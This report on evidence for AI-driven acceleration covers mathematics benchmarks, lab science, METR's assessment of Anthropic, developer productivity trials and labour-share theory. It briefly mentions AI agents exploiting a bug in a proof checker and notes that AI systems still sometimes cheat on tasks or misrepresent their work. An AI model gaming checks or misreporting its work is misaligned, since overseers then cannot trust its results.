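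Slow institutions also matter more for some uses than for others. They could delay a medicine that needs approval in a hundred countries, but a government can use a new weapon without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. AI research is another exception, because the companies that invent the methods can use them the same day.

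## What AI systems have done so far in mathematics, science and AI research

If machines search much faster than people, the results should appear first in mathematics and AI research, where physical experiments and slow adoption cause the least delay. By late 2026, AI systems had produced striking results in both fields, but in many cases the company that built the system chose which results to announce, and outsiders could check only part of the evidence.

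### Mathematics

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 research-level problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong systems.

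The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong official answers would have lowered the early scores only slightly. If they had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a score of 5% would correspond to about 9% on the rest. A bigger concern is that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions. Unsolved problems are a better test because no system can have seen the answers.

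The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left about 1,179 problems, of which people and machines have solved around 41%, according to *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a Noahpinion post by the economist Noah Smith. In the months after October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 of the problems to the solved column of a list started by the mathematician Terence Tao.

In most of these cases, the AI system found a solution that someone had already published. In many others, it combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two, a system wrote an original and valid proof with little human help. Google DeepMind also credits its system Aletheia with solving four Erdős problems autonomously. The number of problems "solved by AI" could therefore be about 100 or only a few, depending on how much of the work the AI must do for a solution to count.

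Tao points out that AI systems are working through a long list of obscure problems and solving the easiest. People wouldn't go through a thousand problems to find the twelve easiest, because their time is too valuable. An AI system can try twenty techniques on each of the thousand, which makes even a very low success rate worthwhile. If an attempt costs $100 and one in a hundred succeeds, each solution costs $10,000 in computing. If a mathematician needs an hour to reject each failed attempt, each solution also takes 99 hours of expert time.

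OpenAI has since made much larger claims. In September 2026 it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof of blowup in the forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

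On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). They include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, and a new result on where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely linked to the prime numbers, cannot be zero. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI acknowledges that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

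The figure of 722 is therefore a count of manuscripts, and the number of correct, new theorems may be lower. To judge how reliable the model is, mathematicians would also need to know how many attempts failed. Even so, a system that produced a few dozen correct and interesting papers at once would be working far faster than any mathematician.

### Checking the proofs

The computer-checkable proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person still has to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one the authors claim to have proved, and decide whether it is new and interesting. The checking program can also have bugs, like the one AI agents exploited in Paglieri and colleagues' experiment.

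Without a Lean proof, specialists have to read the argument, which can take years. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and twelve referees worked on it for several years before reporting that they were 99% certain it was correct. In 2014 Hales and his collaborators finished a version that a computer could check. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether Navier–Stokes flows can blow up, but before paying it waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians.

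Genewein and colleagues' examples of recent AI work include a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of what quantum computers can speed up. They also include two "candidate" refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one by Anthropic's model Claude and one from OpenAI. The hypothesis holds that certain logic problems cannot be solved in less than exponential time, and many other results in computer science depend on it. A confirmed refutation would be one of the most important results in the field, but these candidates may turn out to contain errors.

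If a specialist needed two weeks to read each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, one person would need about 30 years of working time to read them all once. Mathematicians could manage that between them, although only a handful may know a given subfield well enough to help. But a batch of the same size every month would need about 360 full-time referees. A commenter on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, asked how long mathematicians would take to evaluate even a tenth of the results if AI produced thousands of important ones, and noted that mathematicians are reluctant to accept AI-generated proofs they don't understand.

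AI systems can take over some of the work of checking research. A Noahpinion post mentions one that acted as a hostile reviewer and found a serious flaw that human reviewers had missed in a cryptography proof. Tao used AI to find an error in one of his own papers. The Noahpinion post also warns that scientists are using AI to write far more papers, many of them poor, which could overwhelm the review process.

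Human refereeing has probably become the slowest step for AI proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. The evidence is mostly individual cases and mathematicians' impressions, and measuring the delay would require data on waiting times and rejection rates for AI-written papers. For proofs in Lean, software checks correctness quickly, and people mostly have to judge what the theorem means and whether it matters.

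### Laboratory science

In experimental science, someone or something still has to test what an AI system proposes.

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen disputed how much credit Claude deserved, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

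The enzyme system could be real and important whoever deserves the credit. But if Claude had the group's findings, the discovery is weak evidence that Claude could have made it alone. To separate their contributions, outsiders would need a dated record of what the researchers already suspected, what they told Claude, what Claude added and who confirmed it in the laboratory. The same problem will arise whenever scientists discuss unpublished work with an AI system. Scientists could also take credit for ideas that came from an AI system.

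OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. GPT-5 proposed ways to produce a protein, the laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next ones. The cost of producing the protein fell by 40%. The commentator Ole Lehmann, quoted in Noahpinion, says a human researcher might test 20 to 30 combinations in a good month, while this system tested 6,000 in each round. At that rate, one round would take a researcher 17 to 25 years, and Lehmann estimates that the whole project would take about 150 years.

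Much of that speed came from the automated laboratory. A scientist with an ordinary optimisation program could also have sent it 6,000 combinations. To find out what GPT-5 added, someone would have to run the same laboratory with and without the model, on the same budget. The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress, since 150 years' worth of them produced a 40% saving on one process. Still, the project shows that machines can speed up confirming ideas as well as generating them when the experiment is small, cheap and easy to repeat.

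Drug research is harder to speed up in this way. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that look for new uses for existing drugs. Several AI agents propose hypotheses, and the system compares them in a tournament so that researchers can start with the most promising. Researchers still have to run trials in patients to find out whether a drug works for its new use.

### AI research

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. In some situations, AI systems are better than experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But AI systems still sometimes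 cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI model research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. The measure weights each kind of task by staff time. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues instead say the rise began in March.

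Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and they might overrate work that looks finished. Outsiders can't check this without the individual ratings. But this error would have to grow a great deal within six months to explain the whole rise. The index also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times faster. Any larger gain would have to come from help with the tasks that people still lead.

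Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

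The 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. Engineers have presumably already tuned the code for its largest models, which leaves less room for improvement. A test with a clear score also leaves out much of research, such as deciding which question to ask and how to interpret a confusing result.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. Repeating one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

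This is good evidence, from outside the companies that built the models, against treating research as a set of coding tasks. But two papers are a small sample, and the authors may have judged the agents partly by how closely they followed the authors' own approach. A fairer comparison would mix the agents' studies with studies by human newcomers, without telling the judges which were which. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since July.

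### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

The evaluation group METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 inside Anthropic, assessing whether help from AI was speeding up the company's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 15 interviews and on internal data about unreleased models, computing power and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

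The METR team had reason to expect less acceleration, because research was getting harder and progress relied on ever more computing power. A clear acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

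Other measures of how much AI helps give very different results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports how much code its engineers produce. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which staff estimated their own productivity. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site, gives further results from METR's analysis of benchmark scores.

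| What was measured | Change | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff productivity with Anthropic's best internal model | About 12 times | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
| Lines of code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Value of people's work, March 2026 | 2 times | Respondents to METR's survey |
| Pace of progress on benchmarks, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, using Anthropic's data |
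| Pace of progress on benchmarks, models from all developers | 1.4 times | METR |

The largest numbers are the least reliable. METR called the staff polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In METR's own survey, its staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

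Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean. If AI made staff four times as productive, Anthropic should be just as happy if it lost AI but every technical employee worked four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considers an actual gain of that size very unlikely.

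Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, still thinks the rise implies a large gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output in every model he tried. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that AI systems don't use more lines to do the same job. Other METR researchers disagree with his conclusion. Claude checked his mathematics, but no human besides Kwa did.

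The benchmark figures are less subjective. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. But other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, according to Bot Mutiny. The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, making its acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

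Progress looks closer to a steady trend with one jump if only released models are counted. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders who follow only public releases could therefore miss an acceleration for months.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new method like this can raise the pace once, while a feedback loop should keep raising it. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed a large part of the faster pace in late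 2025, and a single year of data can't distinguish the two explanations well.

METR lists reasons the acceleration could be overestimated or underestimated. Its index concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which could make the acceleration look too large. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

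Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

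Even so, outside access changed what the public knows. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in August and found that the public version understated how much progress was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

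### Whether the loop sustains itself

At twice the earlier pace, a year's progress takes six months, which is far from an intelligence explosion. Progress could also stay at that pace indefinitely.

In the growth models, a fully automated loop accelerates if the returns to research effort, $r$, are above 1. With partial automation and a fixed staff and stock of computers, it accelerates only if each doubling of software efficiency multiplies research effort by more than

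$$2^{1/r}$$

Ho and Whitfill estimate $r$ at 1.2 to 1.9, which means each doubling would have to raise total research effort by between 44% and 78%. That is hard to achieve while people still lead most of the work and have to wait for experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

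METR's figure doesn't contradict this, because Anthropic was still adding computing power during the period and the doubling therefore doesn't show what software improvements could do alone. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models without people.

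METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress within the next 12 months. But its staff changed their minds about these limits several times as they received more information, and they express little confidence in the finding. It would be more useful to measure how much research effort each new model adds when staff and computers are held constant. If that gain grew with each model by enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research, the pace of progress would keep rising. A one-off improvement in coding tools would instead raise the pace only once.

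### Whether gains in mathematics and coding carry over

In November 2026, after METR published its report, Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that even rapid progress in mathematics and coding might change little elsewhere. A country could train its best students in mathematics and then give them important jobs, because people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other difficult things well. But it could not get rich by selling mathematical advice, because demand for it is limited. Hanson suspects that AI systems, unlike the students, have to learn most jobs separately, so a superhuman AI mathematician might learn to run a warehouse hardly any faster than today's systems.

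Hanson's doubt depends on why some people are more intelligent than others. They might have a few general methods for learning anything, which a machine could also discover, or their brains might apply a large, inherited set of particular methods more quickly and reliably. Hanson thinks the second explanation is more likely, so he expects AI to take decades to spread through the economy even if it soon becomes vastly better at mathematics and code. He also questions the acceleration itself, which could be a one-time jump or a result of companies training their models to do well on the tests.

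Much of the evidence fits his description. The clearest successes have been in work that can be checked quickly and reliably, such as a test question with a known answer, a Lean proof or code that has to run faster. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents managed the engineering but did not produce research the authors would accept. METR is also unsure how the acceleration it measured applies to broader and less clearly specified tasks. Anthropic's rising success on poorly specified coding problems shows some progress beyond clearly specified tests, but only in coding.

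Hanson's economic evidence is weaker. He writes that AI companies' revenue has levelled off, but OpenAI's appears to have kept growing quickly, at least until late September. Press reports in August put its annualized revenue at just over $40 billion. In late September, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), citing unnamed sources, put it at almost $70 billion.

He also expects that if AI made programmers much more productive, companies' total spending on programmers' wages would rise, and he sees no such rise. But companies could spend more on software and pay the difference to AI suppliers, or get the software they need from fewer programmers. One reader replied that large companies began adapting only about six months ago and have not gone through a yearly hiring plan since. Another gave the example of using AI to make a software library three times faster, only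 for colleagues to reject the new version because they didn't understand or trust it.

Noah Smith agrees with Hanson that progress is uneven but draws almost the opposite conclusion. He thinks AI may never be much better than people at judgement or intuition, but would still be superintelligent in his sense because it combines roughly human reasoning with a computer's speed and memory. A machine that can read an entire scientific literature in minutes could notice a link between two distant fields that no human specialist would see. This is a much lower standard than outperforming large organisations of experts at nearly all cognitive work, and a system could meet it while still being unable to run a hospital.

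Hanson's objection is also weaker against the feedback loop than against rapid economic change. AI research is largely mathematics and coding, so the loop could speed up even if those skills transferred to nothing else. Faster research might then produce methods that let machines learn other jobs from less data. Researchers could test whether the skills transfer by giving one of two otherwise identical models far more training in mathematics and code, then measuring how many examples each needs to learn an unrelated job, such as handling insurance claims or planning deliveries. If the extra training made little difference, Hanson's view would look much stronger.

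## Trials, company data and national statistics

A randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI, is the cleanest way to measure how much more workers can finish with its help. Most trials cover single tasks. For anything larger, researchers rely on company records, app-store data and national statistics. The gains they find shrink at almost every step from one person's task to the whole economy.

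### Trials on single tasks

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three early trials of an assistant that suggested code as programmers typed, a kind of tool that is now several generations old. Together, the trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%.

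A later trial found instead that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers working on open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so a job that would have taken an hour without it took about 71 minutes. The programmers had expected such a job to take 46 minutes with AI, and afterwards they still believed it had taken 48.

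The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects were large and had strict standards, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date. The sample was also small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Skilled people also misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, and this result is more likely to last.

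METR (2026), the organisation behind that trial, started another in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the earlier trial and 4% for the 47 new ones, but both estimates are also consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial.

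Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no gain. METR therefore thinks the true gain from these tools, which are also now out of date, was probably larger than it measured.

As trials get harder to run, researchers rely more on surveys. The 349 technical workers in METR's May survey typically reported working three times as fast with AI, but thought it had at most doubled the value of their work. The gap could arise because AI makes low-value work quick to do. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive display of her data that would once have taken days but adds little to the project. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able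 to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of its kind, found little benefit from AI in laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic code. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

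AI did help with parts of the work. About 69% of people with AI grew cells successfully, against 55% of those without it, although that difference could be due to chance. The people with AI also got further through most of the procedures. But the models often made mistakes when people asked for specific genetic sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. Leading models had already scored higher than experts on written biology tests, so high scores were a poor guide to how much the models would help a beginner in the lab. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with the much stronger models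 of 2026.

### From written code to software that people use

Short trials can't show what happens once staff have had months to learn the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers have reviewed and added to the product.

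Output per engineer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. It barely changed when the company set the target, rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and then kept rising with practice. He and colleagues based their estimates on 564 of the 802 developers in their data. They compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output and with the output of colleagues whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. With strict controls for other month-to-month changes, the gain was about 50%.

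The additional pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But developers chose when to start using AI, so its exact effect remains uncertain. The company also let them use AI without limits, so the result is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even at this company, AI barely helped with old parts of the code.

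By April 2026, AI tools wrote about 90% of the company's pull requests, yet output had only doubled. Companies often publicise the share of code that AI writes, but this is a poor measure of productivity. For example, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that Google's chief executive put the share at 75% of new code.

The additional code created more work for reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, people increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. *Vibe Coding* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers that show review time, bugs and incidents all growing several times faster than individual output. Faros sells software for tracking such problems, so it has a commercial interest in finding them.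 But its data cover 4,000 teams, whereas He and colleagues studied one company that was unusually well placed to use AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gain from AI tools through to finished products, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current non-adopters would have been less reliable, because many people use AI without leaving a public trace.

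The table shows developers' output with all the tools in the study, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as a multiple of their output before AI.

| Stage | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but developers released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, the code reviews and product launches that people still handle. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is between the two values that Jones and Tonetti have used for the whole economy.

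Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Developers had added more new apps since mid-2025, especially to Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered the good ones yet. People also have limited time for apps, so total use might stay flat even if the apps got much better.

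The number of releases may understate the gain if each release now contains more improvements. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. But developers may adopt AI just as they start an ambitious project, which would inflate the measured gains in coding. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

### The materials study that MIT disavowed

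Claims about superintelligence depend more on scientific research than on phone apps. For about six months, one study seemed to have measured AI's effect on research directly. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in random order. The tool supposedly increased the number of materials discovered by 44%, patent filings by 39% and new product prototypes by 17%.

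Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two well-known MIT economists, praised the paper. In January 2025 a computer scientist came to them with doubts about it. They could not resolve them and told the university, which began an internal review. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not explain what was wrong, citing student privacy.

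The paper had looked like unusually strong evidence because it described a randomised design and a large sample, and its results were plausible, with gains that shrank between idea and product. But readers did not know which company it was about and could not examine the data. MIT's decision removes what had looked like the best measurement of whether AI helps materials scientists, though it doesn't show that AI fails to help them.

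He and colleagues also studied an unnamed company whose data outsiders can't inspect. Six researchers worked on the study, and nothing suggests that it has similar problems. Still, one confidential dataset is weak support for a general claim until other teams find the same thing elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues' study is easier to check because much of its data comes from public GitHub records.

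### Profits, adoption and jobs

If AI makes companies more productive, some of the gain should reach their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

That result can understate the benefits. If every company in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to lower their prices, so customers receive the gain. The share of companies reporting any effect can also stay the same while the effect itself grows.

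AI is less common across American firms as a whole. In the Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. But the survey counts a firm as using AI whether one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or agents do most of the firm's work.

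AI may be affecting young people's employment. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Economists disagree about why young workers in jobs exposed to AI have lost ground. Software companies, which have many of these jobs, hired heavily after the pandemic before interest rates rose, so they might have cut back on beginners even without AI. In the first version of their study, in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after allowing for shocks that affected a whole firm. This is good evidence that exposed workers didn't just happen to be at struggling firms, but a healthy firm could still have hired too many junior programmers. A better test would compare how young workers fared at firms that adopted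 AI early and at similar firms that adopted it late.

### National productivity

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Economists had expected 2.8%, Lucia Mutikani reported for Reuters in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and productivity was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

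| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Average since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak period, but only to its long-run average. The timing also makes AI a poor explanation, since growth was faster in 2024 than it has been since coding agents became common. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, attributes the growth up to early 2026 mainly to a recovery from the rapid hiring of 2022, which had lowered output per hour. AI may still have contributed, but the recovery alone is not evidence that it did.

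Workers received 53.0% of these businesses' output in the third quarter, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. Over the year, hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation, about half as much as productivity. Machines replacing workers could lower the labour share, but so could companies gaining more power over prices or wages. The share was already at a record low in early 2026, and some of the decline since then may come from the government's September revision of output and pay data back to 2021.

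### Why the data can't settle the question

A large gain in one industry can be too small to see in national figures, so the gap between 180% more coding activity and 2.1% productivity growth does not show that the gains from AI are imaginary. The software industry is about 2% of American GDP. If it produced 30% more software of the same quality with the same people and machines, GDP would rise by about 0.6%, or 0.2 percentage points a year over three years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has just revised its estimates of productivity growth in both 2024 and 2025 by that amount.

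The studies of individual workers have a different limitation: they measured AI that helps people or does part of their job. A superintelligence would by definition also be better than people at reviewing code, planning products and deciding what to build. The human delays that Demirer and colleagues found might then disappear, or give way to delays in factories and among customers. Their data can't show which, because nobody in the sample had such a system.

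Stronger figures would not prove the claim either. Productivity could grow at 4% a year for a decade because AI proved as useful as electricity, even if no system outperformed large organisations of experts. The data do show that explosive growth has not begun in the United States, and that faster work on single tasks has not so far produced equally large gains in finished products.

If superintelligence were arriving, AI companies' research would probably change first, followed by software and other work on computers. The table lists some signs to look for outside AI companies, roughly in the order they might appear.

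| Statistic | Expected change | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time for human review | Falls while output rises and errors do not | Companies lower their standards and the errors appear later |
| Software releases, weighted by use | Rise nearly as fast as coding activity | A few very popular new products |
| Sales per employee at new companies | Far above those of earlier start-ups | Companies move work to outside suppliers |
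| Productivity in software and research services | Pulls away from other industries | Statisticians change how they measure quality |
| Productivity in the whole economy | Stays far above its usual range for years | Recovery from a recession |

GDP could rise early because building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI systems inside it never do anything useful. Companies' spending on AI is therefore better evidence of what they expect than of what they have achieved.

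Statisticians would notice explosive growth itself within a quarter or two. If output grew 30% a year, it would rise by about 6.8% in a quarter, an increase that now takes almost three years.

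## What economic theory says about wages, ownership and firms

A country can become much richer while its workers become poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year and workers receive 60 of them. If output then grows tenfold, to 1,000, while the labour share falls from 60% to 3%, workers receive 30 units, half their previous total wages. Owners of machines, buildings and land receive 970 instead of 40. To keep total wages at 60, the labour share would have to be 6%.

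In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that income per head had long grown at a roughly constant rate and that workers had received a roughly constant share of total income. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), examines what would happen to both patterns if machines could do all work.

### How machines could take labour's share

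Most machines still need people, so investment in excavators raises the demand for drivers and, in time, their pay. If machines could drive excavators and also build them, a building firm could keep growing without hiring anyone. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, output is

$$Y = AK + BL$$

Here $K$ is the number of machines and $L$ is the number of workers. Each machine produces $A$ and each worker produces $B$. The wage is $B$ however many machines there are. As machines multiply, output grows while total wages stay the same, so the labour share approaches zero.

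How much a household loses depends on what it owns. If everybody owned an equal share of the machines, dividends could replace lost wages. But Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital, so the shift from wages to capital income would probably favour families who already own a lot.

### When wages rise, stagnate or fall

The table applies Trammell and Korinek's formulas to an economy that starts with equal amounts of labour and machinery and then gets a hundred times as many machines. The number of workers and the technology stay the same.

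| How well machines replace people | Output multiplied by | Labour share | Wages multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity of 0.5) | 2 | 50% to 99% | 3.9 |
| Well (elasticity of 2) | 30 | 50% to 9% | 5.5 |
| Perfectly | 51 | 50% to 1% | 1 |
| Perfectly, and resources earn 5% of income | 42 | 47.5% to 0.9% | 0.82 |
| Perfectly, and resources earn 25% of income | 19 | 37.5% to 0.7% | 0.38 |

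When machines are poor substitutes for people, people become the scarce input and receive nearly all the income. This would happen if some essential tasks always needed people, which Jones and Tonetti think is possible. In these models, the labour share is therefore high when growth is slow and low when growth is very fast.

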